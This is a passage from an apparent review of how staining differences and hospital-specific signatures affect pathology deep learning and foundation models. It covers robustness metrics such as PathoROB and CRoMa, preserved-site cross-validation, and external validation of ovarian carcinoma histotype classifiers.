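A change of staining can harm a model's performance much more, even within one laboratory. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of stain variation and color normalization for prognostic predictions in pathology*, trained networks to predict whether early lung cancers would spread to the brain or elsewhere in the central nervous system. They used tumour blocks from 154 patients, and the cancer had spread in 63 of them. One laboratory cut and stained a section from each block, then cut and stained another about eight months later from tissue 10 to 20 µm away. The first batch was darker, which hid some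 detail in the nuclei.

In each of three rounds, Lin and colleagues trained networks on 118 patients and tested them on the other 36. Networks trained on first-batch slides had an average AUC of 0.81 on the test patients' first-batch slides, but 0.53 on the same patients' second-batch slides. Networks trained on second-batch slides averaged 0.74 on second-batch slides and 0.52 on first-batch slides. With 108 test patients over the three rounds, each average is uncertain by roughly 0.05, much less than either drop.

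A constant offset cannot explain this result, because it would not change the AUC. The networks probably relied on fine detail that looked different or was not visible in the other batch. They were also more fragile than the classifiers in the Stockholm study. Lin and colleagues used only 118 patients to retrain every layer of a small network originally trained on everyday photographs, and pathologists do little better than chance at the same task. A frozen foundation model might have lost less.

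### Comparison with the loss on new patients

These experiments cover only part of what differs between hospitals. A laboratory fixes a tumour and embeds it in wax only once, so comparing sections from the same block cannot measure the effect of those steps. The sarcoma sections were also all the same thickness, so the effect of thickness was not tested. Preparing the same tissue repeatedly also cannot measure the effect of differences between patients, which piece of a tumour a pathologist samples, or how common each disease is.

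The losses are also hard to compare with those on new patients at one hospital. Models lost between 0.1 and 28 percentage points of accuracy on new patients in the patch-wise and patient-wise comparisons, depending on the task, and 20 to 27 points on new slides in PANDA-PLUS-Bench. The foundation models in the sarcoma study lost 6 to 18 points, but their starting accuracy was already measured on new patients. Their loss therefore comes on top of any loss from moving to new patients, and it reflects differences between patients as well as in technique.

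Lin and colleagues' result is the closest to a direct comparison, since their test patients were new in both batches and only the preparation changed. For this task and this type of network, a second round of staining in the same laboratory removed about 90% of the networks' advantage over guessing on new patients.

Researchers could also use the same slides to compare the loss from new patients with the loss from a change in technique. They would test each network on four sets: known and new patients, each in the old and the new batch. To test known patients in the old batch, they would hold back some of those patients' patches from training. The difference between known and new patients within a batch would measure the loss from new patients, and the difference between batches for the same patients would measure the loss from technique. Both measurements would use the same network, task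 and scale.

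## Archive studies: hospital signatures in slides and foundation models

Most researchers cannot have the same tissue stained in 30 laboratories, so they work with archives in which each hospital prepared slides of its own patients. The Cancer Genome Atlas records which institution supplied each slide, so researchers can test whether a network recognises the hospital and whether this affects its other predictions.

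### Recognising the hospital in The Cancer Genome Atlas

In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained a separate network for each of six cancer types to identify the hospital from patches about 0.3 mm wide. The average AUC for telling one hospital from the rest ranged from 0.964 for squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. Hospitals supplied different cancers, which complicates the variance shares in HistoAtlas, but this could not help these networks identify the hospital because each covered a single cancer type.

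Patients also differed between hospitals. Tumour stage varied significantly in all six cancer types, and most patients' cancers progressed within three years at only two of the larger contributors of breast cancer slides. To test how well such differences identify a hospital, Howard and colleagues trained another network on clinical characteristics alone. Its average AUC was 0.623. Most of the signature therefore seems to come from how the slides are prepared and scanned, although clinical records do not capture everything about how a hospital's tumours look.

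Correcting the colours did not remove the signature. The average AUC stayed above 0.85 in every cancer type with each method Howard and colleagues tried, including conversion to greyscale. Texture is one likely reason. In the colour-corrected breast cancer slides, texture measures, such as the contrast between neighbouring pixels, still differed more between hospitals than any colour measure did.

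They also created an artificial signature in slides from one hospital, the University of Pittsburgh. They raised the hue, saturation and brightness of 23 patients' slides by up to 5% and left those of 46 others unchanged. A network picked out the altered slides with an AUC of 1.00, and the AUC was still at least 0.934 after colour correction.

*Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2023) showed that a network can pick up the signature without special training. The study used 8,579 slides from 141 institutions and two encoders with the same architecture. DenseNet was trained only on everyday photographs, while KimiaNet was trained to sort slides from the archive into 30 cancer types. A small classifier trained on the embeddings identified the institution with 70% accuracy for DenseNet and 86% for KimiaNet.

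These two figures cover only the 24 institutions that each supplied more than 1% of the slides. Among the smaller contributors, accuracy was 53% and 75%. Patients with several slides appeared only in the training set, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising a patient. It identified slides from one supplier, Indivumed, almost perfectly, perhaps because they have a purplish stain regardless of the organ.

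Dehkharghanian and colleagues conclude that KimiaNet learned to recognise institutions because doing so helps to classify cancers. It would have helped in training, since 57 of the institutions supplied only one type of cancer. KimiaNet's embeddings also identified the institution more accurately than DenseNet's within each cancer type, by 14 percentage points on average, so the advantage does not come only from knowing the cancer type. Another possible explanation is that training on tissue produces a more detailed description of a slide in general, including its stain and texture, even if the network does not use those details to classify cancers.

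The signature has a clearer effect on searches for similar archived cases. Dehkharghanian and colleagues searched 40 prostate cancer slides, ten of them from the University of Pittsburgh, and retrieved the five closest matches to each of those ten. Of the 50 matches, 43 came from Pittsburgh, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

### Preserved-site cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation splits patients into folds, groups that take turns as the test set. Each hospital's patients usually end up in several folds, so a model can score higher by recognising the hospital. Howard and colleagues proposed preserved-site cross-validation, which keeps all of a hospital's patients in one fold.

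Assigning hospitals to folds at random could leave one fold with nearly all the patients who have a rare diagnosis. Suppose a researcher wants two folds from these four invented hospitals:

| Hospital | High-grade patients | Low-grade patients |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 10 |
| C | 24 | 4 |
| D | 16 | 8 |

The method has four steps:

1. Count the patients with each diagnosis at each hospital. Here the totals are 80 high-grade and 24 low-grade.
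2. Divide the totals by the number of folds to get the ideal fold, which has 40 high-grade and 12 low-grade patients.
3. Assign each hospital to exactly one fold so that the folds are as close as possible to the ideal.
4. Train on all the folds except one, test on that one, and repeat until every fold has been the test set.

In step 3, the researcher minimises

error = Σ (patients with a diagnosis in a fold − ideal number)²

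where the sum runs over every diagnosis and every fold. Pairing A with C gives folds of 54 and 26 high-grade patients and 6 and 18 low-grade patients, with an error of 14² + 14² + 6² + 6² = 464. Pairing A with D gives an error of 80. Pairing A with B gives two ideal folds and an error of 0. Real archives have too many hospitals to try every combination by hand, so Howard and colleagues used optimisation software.

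The study compared ordinary and preserved-site cross-validation, with three folds each, on 58 prediction tasks, including tumour type, mutations, survival and ancestry. The preserved-site folds were perfectly balanced for 32 tasks and off by more than ten patients for seven. On average, the AUC was 0.069 lower with preserved-site cross-validation. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict under ordinary cross-validation, 20 (36%) were no longer predictable with preserved-site folds. Colour correction or random colour changes during training reduced the share of features lost in this way to between 18% and 27%.

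| Predicted feature | Cancer | AUC, ordinary | AUC, preserved-site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Progression within three years | Lung, squamous cell | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mucinous type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

AUC fell least for features that pathologists can see under the microscope. It hardly changed for distinguishing lobular from ductal breast cancer or for grading kidney cancer. The mucinous type of colorectal cancer is a partial exception, but its cross-validation folds were poorly balanced. Pathologists also identify ovarian histotypes by eye, so hospital signatures may inflate scores for histotype less than scores for mutations or survival.

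The drop in AUC can reflect both the loss of shortcuts based on the training hospitals and the difficulty of handling slides from unfamiliar laboratories. Even a model that had never relied on a shortcut could therefore do worse in a preserved-site test. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that preserved-site cross-validation can also hide a real link between tissue and outcome if that link exists at only one hospital.

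A more direct test for the shortcut used slides from the University of Chicago, the only contributor of breast cancer slides where most patients had African ancestry. A network that has learned to associate Chicago's slides with African ancestry should make more mistakes on Chicago's patients of European ancestry. False predictions of African ancestry were more common when other Chicago patients had been in the training set. However, the test involved only 20 patients, three of them of European ancestry. The significance test treated their 2,206 patches as independent, which greatly overstates the evidence.

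### The Robustness Index

These studies used networks pre-trained on photographs or on cancer labels. Foundation models learn from far more slides, and their developers hoped that this variety would make the models less sensitive to which hospital a slide came from. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten foundation models by examining which patches have similar embeddings.

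For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours. They then defined the Robustness Index as

R = (number of neighbours with the same diagnosis) / (number of neighbours from the same hospital)

with both counts added up over all patches before the division. An index above 1 means that neighbours share a diagnosis more often than a hospital.

The table shows how the ten nearest neighbours of a low-grade patch from hospital A might divide under two invented encoders. The example uses only ten neighbours to keep the numbers small. The last row gives a later version of the index, which leaves out neighbours that match the patch in both diagnosis and hospital, or in neither.

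| Neighbours of a low-grade patch from hospital A | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-grade, hospital A | 4 | 8 |
| Low-grade, hospital B | 3 | 0 |
| High-grade, hospital A | 2 | 2 |
| High-grade, hospital B | 1 | 0 |
| Original index | 7/6 = 1.17 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Later index | 3/(3 + 2) = 0.60 | 0/(0 + 2) = 0 |

Encoder 2 scores 0.80 on the original index even though none of its neighbours is a low-grade patch from the other hospital. The eight neighbours that match in both grade and hospital count in the numerator and the denominator, which moves the ratio closer to 1.

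De Jong and colleagues used 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, covering five cancer types and five institutions. Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only model above 1. UNI2 and the first Virchow scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Simple classifiers trained on the foundation models' embeddings identified the institution with 93 to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69 to 83%. The researchers do not mention keeping all ten patches from a slide in the same fold. If patches from the same slide were split across folds, recognising the slide would have raised both accuracies.

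De Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a patch the most common diagnosis among its neighbours. They looked at breast and colon cancer, for which all five institutions had supplied slides. If the institution had no influence, about one in five of the neighbours responsible for a wrong diagnosis would have come from the patch's own institution. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest neighbours responsible for a wrong diagnosis came from there.

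### PathoROB and the change of scale

De Jong, Kömen and other researchers then developed PathoROB, a public benchmark published in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped create it, PathoROB contains around 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres and covers 28 tissue and cancer classes. Classifiers could identify the hospital from the embeddings of 20 foundation models with 88 to 98% accuracy.

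PathoROB uses the later version of the index:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours from another hospital with the same diagnosis, and OS is the number from the same hospital with another diagnosis. Both are again totals over all patches. The index runs from 0 to 1, and a value of 0.5 means the two kinds of neighbour are equally common.

The two versions of the index share a name but use different scales. A score of 0.74 on the original index, like that of Phikon-v2, means that the hospital outweighs the diagnosis, whereas the same score on the PathoROB index would mean that the diagnosis outweighs the hospital by almost three to one. Converting between them requires knowing how many neighbours match on both diagnosis and hospital.

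In their summary of PathoROB, Ebbert and Della Corte report that its 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on the robustness index, and that a model's score correlated with the size of its training set (0.692). Fine-tuning raised the index by 0.048 to 0.366 in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*.

### CRoMa, a margin for every patch

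*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) identified three flaws in the PathoROB index. The index counts neighbours but ignores how close they are. It gives one score for a whole dataset, which can hide a group of patches on which the encoder does badly. It also leaves out any patch that has no SO or OS neighbours within the chosen range.

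The last flaw had a large effect on Camelyon, the part of PathoROB with normal and cancerous lymph node tissue from two hospitals. Grisi and colleagues followed PathoROB's procedure and considered the 11 nearest neighbours of each patch, most of which shared its diagnosis and hospital. The first SO or OS neighbour typically appeared at about rank 149, so only 10 to 46% of the patches contributed to an encoder's score, depending on the encoder. Two encoders' scores could therefore be based on different sets of patches.

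Grisi and colleagues proposed the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin, or CRoMa, in July 2026. For each patch, they search outwards until they have found five SO and five OS neighbours, however far away these are. They then calculate

CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

where d_OS and d_SO are the average distances to the two sets of neighbours. Suppose the SO neighbours of a low-grade patch are at an average distance of 0.2 and its OS neighbours at 0.3. The margin is 0.1/0.5 = +0.2, so the diagnosis matters more than the hospital. If the distances were the other way round, the margin would be −0.2. Doubling every distance leaves the margin unchanged, which makes it possible to compare encoders whose embeddings are spread out differently.

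Grisi and colleagues tested 20 pathology encoders on 20,400 Camelyon patches, divided equally among the combinations of diagnosis and hospital. The table shows seven of the encoders and the general-image encoder DINOv2.

| Encoder | Hospital recovered (balanced accuracy) | PathoROB index | Median CRoMa | Patches with a margin of zero or less | Average margin of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
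| Virchow2 | 96% | 0.81 | 0.20 | 13% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 95% | 0.66 | 0.20 | 23% | −0.20 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 93% | 0.84 | 0.19 | 9% | −0.07 |
| UNI2 | 99% | 0.52 | 0.04 | 37% | −0.21 |
| UNI | 100% | 0.11 | −0.03 | 65% | −0.22 |
| Phikon-v2 | 100% | 0.02 | −0.21 | 93% | −0.50 |
| Hibou-L | 100% | 0.01 | −0.44 | 99% | −0.66 |
| DINOv2 | 91% | 0.56 | 0.05 | 35% | −0.18 |

Across the 20 pathology encoders, nearest-neighbour classifiers identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 91 to 100%. The median margins ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and 13 were positive. At a margin of 0.20, the OS neighbours are 1.5 times as far away as the SO neighbours, while at −0.44, the SO neighbours are about 2.6 times as far away as the OS neighbours.

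For every encoder, the hospital outweighed the diagnosis in some patches. Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median margin, but CONCH had more of these patches, with worse margins, so a hospital comparing the two by median alone would miss the difference.

More training data did not guarantee a better margin. Hibou-L was trained on over a million slides and CONCH on about 21,000, yet CONCH tied for the highest median margin and Hibou-L had the lowest. CONCH also learned from text describing its images, which may have directed it towards features that pathologists mention. DINOv2 had a higher median than about half of the pathology encoders, although it was less accurate at recognising tumour.

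CRoMa, Grisi and colleagues' measure, adds little to simpler measures for ranking encoders. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the PathoROB index's ranking and −0.94 with a ranking by how accurately a classifier could identify the hospital. CRoMa's main advantage is that it scores every patch, so researchers can look for the kinds of tissue on which the hospital affects an encoder most.

Camelyon is also an unusually hard case, because one hospital's slides are much more purple than the other's. On four cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the median margins ranged from −0.01 to 0.40, and on oesophageal tissue from 0.11 to 0.58. The encoders ranked in much the same order on all three datasets, except for Midnight-12k, which was trained only on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas and ranked seventh on Camelyon but first on the other two. Training on the archive explains only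 part of this, since the model also ranked first on oesophageal slides from elsewhere.

The margin depends on how different the diagnoses look as well as on the hospitals. Grisi and colleagues tested four encoders that produce one embedding for a whole slide, using prostate biopsies from two hospitals. Across the encoders, the median margin ranged from −0.41 to 0.26 for separating cancer from benign tissue, and from −0.47 to −0.09 for separating six grade groups. The grading set had more biopsies and a different mix of patients, so the finer categories may not be the only cause of the difference. But the result suggests that a hospital signature could matter more when separating low-grade from high-grade serous carcinoma, which resemble each other more than tumour resembles normal tissue.

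### When a signature affects the diagnosis

As with the similarity tests on single patches, an embedding can score poorly on a distance-based measure and still support correct diagnoses. Suppose an embedding contains two numbers, nuclear size and colour. Low-grade and high-grade tumours differ by an average of 2 in nuclear size, and the two hospitals differ by an average of 4 in colour. With no other variation, the straight-line distance from a patch is 4 to its SO neighbours and 2 to its OS neighbours, so CRoMa is (2 − 4)/(2 + 4), or −0.33. A classifier that uses only nuclear size would still make the same diagnosis at both hospitals.

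The Camelyon results show that an encoder's features can contain information about both the diagnosis and the hospital. Nearest-neighbour classifiers distinguished tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of 93 to 99%, even with encoders whose features also identified the hospital almost perfectly. Both hospitals had supplied labelled tumour and normal patches, so a patch usually had close neighbours from the same hospital with the same diagnosis.

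A skin cancer benchmark offers weak evidence that embeddings lead to better diagnoses when they are less specific to each hospital. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) used eight encoders to classify 621 slides from Valencia and Granada into six tumour types. The two hospitals used different makes of scanner.

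To measure the signature, they averaged each slide's patch embeddings and reduced the result to a point on a two-dimensional map. They then calculated a silhouette score, which compares a slide's average distance a to the other slides from its own hospital with its average distance b to slides from the other hospital:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

The average over all slides is close to 0 if the hospitals overlap on the map and close to 1 if they form separate clusters. Unlike the Robustness Index, this average does not require a diagnosis for each slide. However, the map can distort distances between the original embeddings.

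| Encoder | Silhouette score | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 0.03 | 82% |
| CONCH | 0.10 | 83% |
| CHIEF | 0.28 | 81% |
| Virchow2 | 0.30 | 87% |
| MUSK | 0.31 | 82% |
| UNI | 0.60 | 81% |
| GPFM | 0.62 | 81% |
| PLIP | 0.69 | 68% |

The accuracies are for attention-based classifiers. Meseguer and colleagues report that the silhouette score accounts for 35% of the variance in accuracy between encoders. Without PLIP, an encoder trained on pathology images from Twitter, the share falls to about 9%. Virchow2 was the most accurate despite a visible hospital signature. The training and test slides came from the same two hospitals, so the benchmark could not measure how much the signature would affect accuracy at a third.

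Carretero and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by varying the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides from none to complete. They averaged each encoder's balanced accuracy over this range. On breast cancer slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, with attention-based classifiers, CONCH averaged 89% and KEEP 86%, compared with 62 to 67% for the other four encoders.

CONCH and KEEP also had the weakest hospital signatures, so these results fit the idea that a weak signature protects a classifier. The lymph node results fit less well, because KEEP averaged 55% on those slides, the lowest of the six encoders and barely better than guessing. The average combines an encoder's initial accuracy with its decline, so KEEP may have been poor at finding lymph node tumours even without a shortcut. The choice of classifier also made a difference, with attention-based classifiers averaging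 about one percentage point more than transformers, a more complex design, when both used the same encoders.

These experiments show how hospital signatures can affect models under conditions that the researchers created. In the original collections, the two chosen hospitals had similar mixes of diagnoses. Cramér's V between hospital and diagnosis, calculated from the published slide counts, was between 0.03 and 0.07, compared with 1 at the end of the experiment. Many other archives have much stronger links between hospital and diagnosis. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, for example, 57 institutions each have only one cancer type. BIFOLD describes a model that had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue and confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal.

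Grisi and colleagues tested whether CRoMa could predict which encoders are most vulnerable. Like Carretero and colleagues, they trained simple classifiers on embeddings while strengthening the link between hospital and diagnosis. They measured each drop in accuracy as a share of the classifier's original advantage over guessing. With two diagnoses, for example, a fall from 95% to 79% removes about 35% of that advantage, while a fall from 60% to 50% removes all of it.

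Encoders with higher median margins lost less, with a rank correlation of 0.88 on Camelyon and 0.93 on each of the other two PathoROB datasets. The PathoROB index predicted the loss almost as well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92, so its flaws matter less for this use. A negative margin does not always mean a large loss. Among the four whole-slide encoders, MOOZY had a slightly negative median margin but lost the least, 6.5%, while PRISM had the highest margin and lost 7.8%.

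CRoMa correlated less strongly with the loss at hospitals that had supplied no training slides (0.64 to 0.85), probably because shortcuts are not the only cause of losses there. CRoMa also requires researchers to know which hospital each slide came from, and a hospital label combines the effects of staining, scanning and patients. Grisi and colleagues therefore recommend using CRoMa to compare encoders before training a classifier, but not as a substitute for external validation.

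## Tests of ovarian carcinoma models at new hospitals

External validations of ovarian cancer models are rare. A systematic search up to May 2023 found 45 studies describing 80 models that analyse ovarian cancer slides. Researchers had tested only seven of these models on ovarian cancer patients from an independent source, and performance clearly fell in every test but one. One of the 45 studies reported sorting slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas into five histotypes, although the archive's ovarian slides show only serous carcinoma.

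Breen and colleagues attribute the lack of external tests to a shortage of public slides. In their own comparison from Leeds, they used the two outside collections available to them.

### Seventeen encoders on four sets of slides

Breen and colleagues compared 14 foundation models and three networks trained on everyday photographs. They used each as an encoder for the same kind of attention-based classifier and tried more than 150 combinations of settings per encoder. The table gives the number of slides, with the number of patients in brackets where it is known and different.

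| Histotype | Leeds training set | Leeds hold-out set | Transcanadian Study | OCEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade serous | 1,266 (308) | 20 (7) | 30 | 217 |
| Low-grade serous | 92 (21) | 20 (6) | 9 | 42 |
| Clear cell | 198 (45) | 20 (7) | 20 | 94 |
| Endometrioid | 209 (38) | 20 (5) | 11 | 119 |
| Mucinous | 99 (22) | 20 (5) | 10 | 41 |
| Total | 1,864 (434) | 100 (30) | 80 | 513 |

In cross-validation, each classifier trained on 60% of the 434 patients, so it learned low-grade serous carcinoma from about 13 women. For the other three tests, the researchers averaged the predictions of the five classifiers from cross-validation, which together had used all the patients. The balanced accuracies in the next table, for six of the encoders, come from the appendix to Breen and colleagues' preprint.

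| Encoder | Leeds cross-validation | Leeds hold-out | Transcanadian Study | OCEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-optimus-0 | 72.2% | 89.0% | 96.7% | 74.0% |
| UNI | 73.2% | 88.0% | 93.2% | 77.2% |
| Virchow2 | 74.7% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 79.8% |
| GPFM | 70.9% | 82.0% | 98.3% | 74.5% |
| Hibou-B | 67.7% | 87.0% | 91.1% | 65.4% |
| ResNet50, trained on photographs | 57.1% | 66.0% | 69.2% | 52.4% |

H-optimus-0 had the highest average across the four tests, 83.0%, and Breen and colleagues call it the best model. UNI averaged 82.9% and took about a quarter of the time per slide. The paper's conclusion gives the OCEAN result for H-optimus-0 as 80%, but its abstract and appendix give 74%. The 80% appears to be Virchow2's score.

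An encoder's rank on one outside collection was a poor predictor of its rank on the other. GPFM ranked first of the 17 encoders on the Canadian slides but fifth on OCEAN. Virchow2 ranked first on OCEAN but had one of the lower scores among foundation models on the Canadian slides.

The choice of test set had a more consistent effect. All 17 encoders scored 5 to 22 points lower on OCEAN than on the Leeds hold-out set. Sixteen scored higher on the Canadian slides than on the hold-out set, and Virchow2 scored the same on both. The 17 results are not independent because they come from the same patients, but a quirk of one encoder cannot explain the pattern.

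### Two internal scores, 17 points apart

With H-optimus-0, the classifier scored 15 points lower on OCEAN than on the hold-out set, but almost two points higher than in cross-validation. Both internal tests used new patients from Leeds, so the apparent effect of moving to new hospitals depends on which test is used as the baseline.

The cross-validation slides included tumours from patients who had received chemotherapy before surgery, and the hold-out slides did not, but this explains little of the gap. In cross-validation, H-optimus-0 reached 64.7% on slides from treated patients, misclassifying every endometrioid slide among them, and 71.0% on slides from untreated patients. The second figure is still 18 points below the hold-out result, which also came from untreated patients.

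Averaging five classifiers probably helped in the hold-out test. Chance may have too, because each histotype in the hold-out set comes from only five to seven patients. If one mucinous patient had four slides and the classifier got them all wrong, balanced accuracy would fall by four points.

The published 95% confidence interval for the hold-out result is 83.1 to 94.3%. That is about the width expected from 100 independent slides, but the slides came from 30 patients. If errors on two slides from the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be about 2.2 and the interval would run from roughly 81 to 97%. The intervals for the external tests are 91.1 to 100% for the Canadian slides and 69.9 to 78.1% for OCEAN. The Canadian set has one slide per patient, but only nine patients with low-grade serous carcinoma, so a single error among them lowers the result by more than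 two points.

The AUC is not enough to tell whether a hospital offset caused the loss on OCEAN. It was 0.963 on the hold-out set and 0.952 on OCEAN, while balanced accuracy fell by 15 points. An offset would have this effect, as in the worked example. But cross-validation at Leeds, with no change of hospital, gave an AUC of 0.947 and a balanced accuracy of 72.2%, nearly the same as on OCEAN. Decision thresholds poorly suited to the rare histotypes could produce a high AUC with a low balanced accuracy in both tests. In both, the classifier often confused low-grade with high-grade serous carcinoma, and its F1 score for the low-grade type was 0.44 in cross-validation and 0.58 on OCEAN.

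### Why the Canadian slides were easier

The Canadian collection has one clean slide from each untreated patient, and Breen and colleagues describe it as a best case for research. In ordinary practice, pathologists also sample parts of a tumour that are harder to cut and interpret, such as dead or calcified tissue.

Errors in the Leeds labels account for much of the rest. The classifier disagreed with the reference diagnosis on 11 of the 100 hold-out slides. Two pathologists from the team reviewed these slides and found that the classifier was right and the reference label wrong on six of them. With those labels corrected, the classifier was right on 95% of the slides, close to its 96.7% on the Canadian slides. Reviewing only disagreements can only raise a model's score, because it misses slides where the model matches a wrong label. However, the team later searched the internal data for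 other labelling errors and found none.

The histopathologist who checked the Leeds diagnoses had missed the wrong labels. The origin of the OCEAN labels is unknown, so some of the apparent errors there may be correct diagnoses too.

OCEAN also contains slides of much lower quality. The two pathologists looked at 100 of its slides and found eight with many holes left by punching out tissue for research, two that were almost entirely dead tissue, and one that the scanner had stitched together incorrectly. Colours varied, and the collection included both small biopsies and large surgical specimens. Even if the classifier had misdiagnosed all 11 defective slides, they would explain less than half of an error rate of around 26%. The rest could come from differences in staining or scanning, chemotherapy, biopsies with little tumour, or incorrect labels. Breen and colleagues did not score the classifier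 separately on these groups of slides, so the study does not show how much each factor contributed.

### The OCEAN competition

The 513 slides came from the public training set of a competition that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. Asadi-Aghbolaghi, Farahani and colleagues describe the results in *Machine Learning-driven Histotype Diagnosis of Ovarian Carcinoma*. The organisers collected more than 2,400 images from 24 centres, and 1,326 teams submitted 35,279 entries. Teams could check their scores on a public test set during the competition, and the organisers used a private test set of 1,488 images to choose the winners. The ten best balanced accuracies ranged from 61 to 68% on the public test set and from 58 to 66% on the private one.

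These scores are lower than the Leeds classifier's 74%, but the tasks differ. Competitors had to assign each image to one of six classes, the five histotypes and "other". The "other" class covered rare ovarian cancers and normal tissue, and the training set contained no examples of it. Its 147 images made up about 8% of the two test sets but determined a sixth of the score, because balanced accuracy weights each class equally.

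A classifier that knows only five histotypes gets every "other" image wrong. If its average accuracy over the five is r, its balanced accuracy over six classes is

(5 × r + 0) / 6

This comes to 62% for H-optimus-0, which scored 74%, and 67% for Virchow2, which scored 79.8%. Both results are close to the range of the top ten. This does not prove that the Leeds classifiers would have matched the winners, because the private test used different images. Some were tissue microarray cores, which are small discs of tissue punched from many tumours and arranged on one slide. A core shows far less of a tumour than a whole slide does.

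The competition is also a weaker test of how models perform at new hospitals than the number of centres suggests. Asadi-Aghbolaghi and colleagues report 24 centres for the whole collection, and a model could already have learned the staining of any centre that supplied both training and test images.

Pulido and Arias-Mendoza (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of a Deep Learning Model for Ovarian Cancer*, indicate how much it might help to train a classifier on slides from the centres where it is tested. They used tenfold cross-validation on the 538 images of the OCEAN training set, and their best model had a balanced accuracy of 85.4%. The set consists of the 513 slides that Breen and colleagues used and 25 further images, probably microarray cores. On those 513 slides, the best Leeds classifier reached 80%, although it had trained on more than three times as many slides.

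Training on slides from the same centres could explain part of this difference of about six points. Other possible causes are learning the organisers' labelling habits and a better classifier, since Pulido and Arias-Mendoza compared several designs and report the best one. Leakage is also possible, because the OCEAN slides come from an unknown number of patients.

Pulido and Arias-Mendoza also tested how well their method sorted slides of high-grade serous tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas into four molecular subtypes, but this was not a test of histotype diagnosis at new hospitals.

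### From Vancouver to Calgary and Amsterdam

Of the models tested externally before May 2023, only one, from Vancouver, did not perform clearly worse in the external test. Boschman's 2022 thesis, *Generalizable deep learning models for epithelial ovarian carcinoma classification*, describes four networks trained on 948 slides from 485 patients. The work also appeared as a journal article, *Deep learning-based histotype diagnosis of ovarian carcinoma whole-slide pathology images* (2022). The best network agreed with the reference diagnosis for 81% of 60 patients from Calgary. According to Breen and colleagues, its balanced accuracy was 81% in cross-validation and 80% in the external test.

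With 60 patients, the external figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed. The network also had advantages over other models of its time: the largest training set of any externally tested ovarian model, unusually detailed labels, and three methods of colour correction.

As at Leeds, the network may have been right in some of the cases counted as errors. Two specialist pathologists examined eight misclassified Calgary cases without knowing the reference diagnosis, and agreed with the network in four. The reference diagnosis was based on more information than the slide alone, so it may still have been right in some of these four cases.

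The Vancouver group later developed AIDA, which trains a network to rely less on differences between hospitals. In *Performance Assessment of a Deep Learning–based Algorithm for Ovarian Cancer Histotyping*, Zelisse (2025) tested the Vancouver-trained version on patients who had surgery at Amsterdam University Medical Center between 1985 and 2022. Each diagnosis combined the votes of fifteen separately trained copies of the model, and the balanced accuracy was 79.7%.

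AIDA's accuracy was 90.9% for clear cell and 89.8% for low-grade serous carcinoma, but 62.4% for endometrioid carcinoma. The overall figure was 79.7%, so the high-grade serous and mucinous types must have averaged about 78%. AIDA often labelled endometrioid tumours as high-grade or low-grade serous, and mucinous tumours as endometrioid. Low-grade serous carcinoma, one of the hardest histotypes for the Leeds classifier, was one of the easiest for AIDA. How hard a histotype is to classify seems to depend on the training patients and the test slides as well as on the tumour itself.

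The Amsterdam cases span 37 years, during which staining and diagnostic rules changed. Outdated labels could therefore cause some of the model's correct predictions to be scored as errors, especially for endometrioid carcinoma.

### Extra slides for misclassified patients

After the first test, Zelisse scanned up to three more slides for each misclassified patient and retrained AIDA. Balanced accuracy rose to 85.8% when the diagnosis came from a single slide and to 82.6% when it came from a vote across the patient's slides. Retraining may well have improved the model, but adding slides for misclassified patients could raise the score even if the model had not improved.

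In an invented example, a fixed model diagnoses 100 patients from one slide each and gets 80 right. On a new slide, it would be right 90% of the time for those 80 patients and 30% of the time for the other 20. The table gives the model's accuracy after new slides replace the old ones, either for only the 20 misclassified patients or for all 100.

| Patients with new slides | One new slide each | Majority of three new slides |
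|---|---|---|
| Only the 20 misclassified | 86% | 84% |
| All 100 | 78% | 82% |

The model is the same throughout. Retesting only the misclassified patients corrects some errors and cannot introduce new ones. With one new slide per patient, this gives a result eight points higher than rescanning everyone. In the first row, single slides also do better than voting, as they did in Amsterdam, although voting normally helps. The example's numbers are arbitrary, so this resemblance is only a hint.

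The bias could instead lower the measured accuracy if every slide counted separately in the score, because patients with difficult tumours would contribute up to four slides each and the others only one.

A second problem with retraining AIDA on Amsterdam slides is that Amsterdam is then no longer a new hospital. If the test included other slides from the same patients, the score would also reflect leakage between each patient's slides. A fair test would retrain the model on extra slides from a random sample of patients and test it on new Amsterdam patients. In practice, a hospital also could not select misdiagnosed patients for retraining, since it does not know in advance which diagnoses are wrong. The 79.7% is therefore the better estimate of how a Vancouver model performs when first used in Amsterdam.

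### Four hospitals in Seoul

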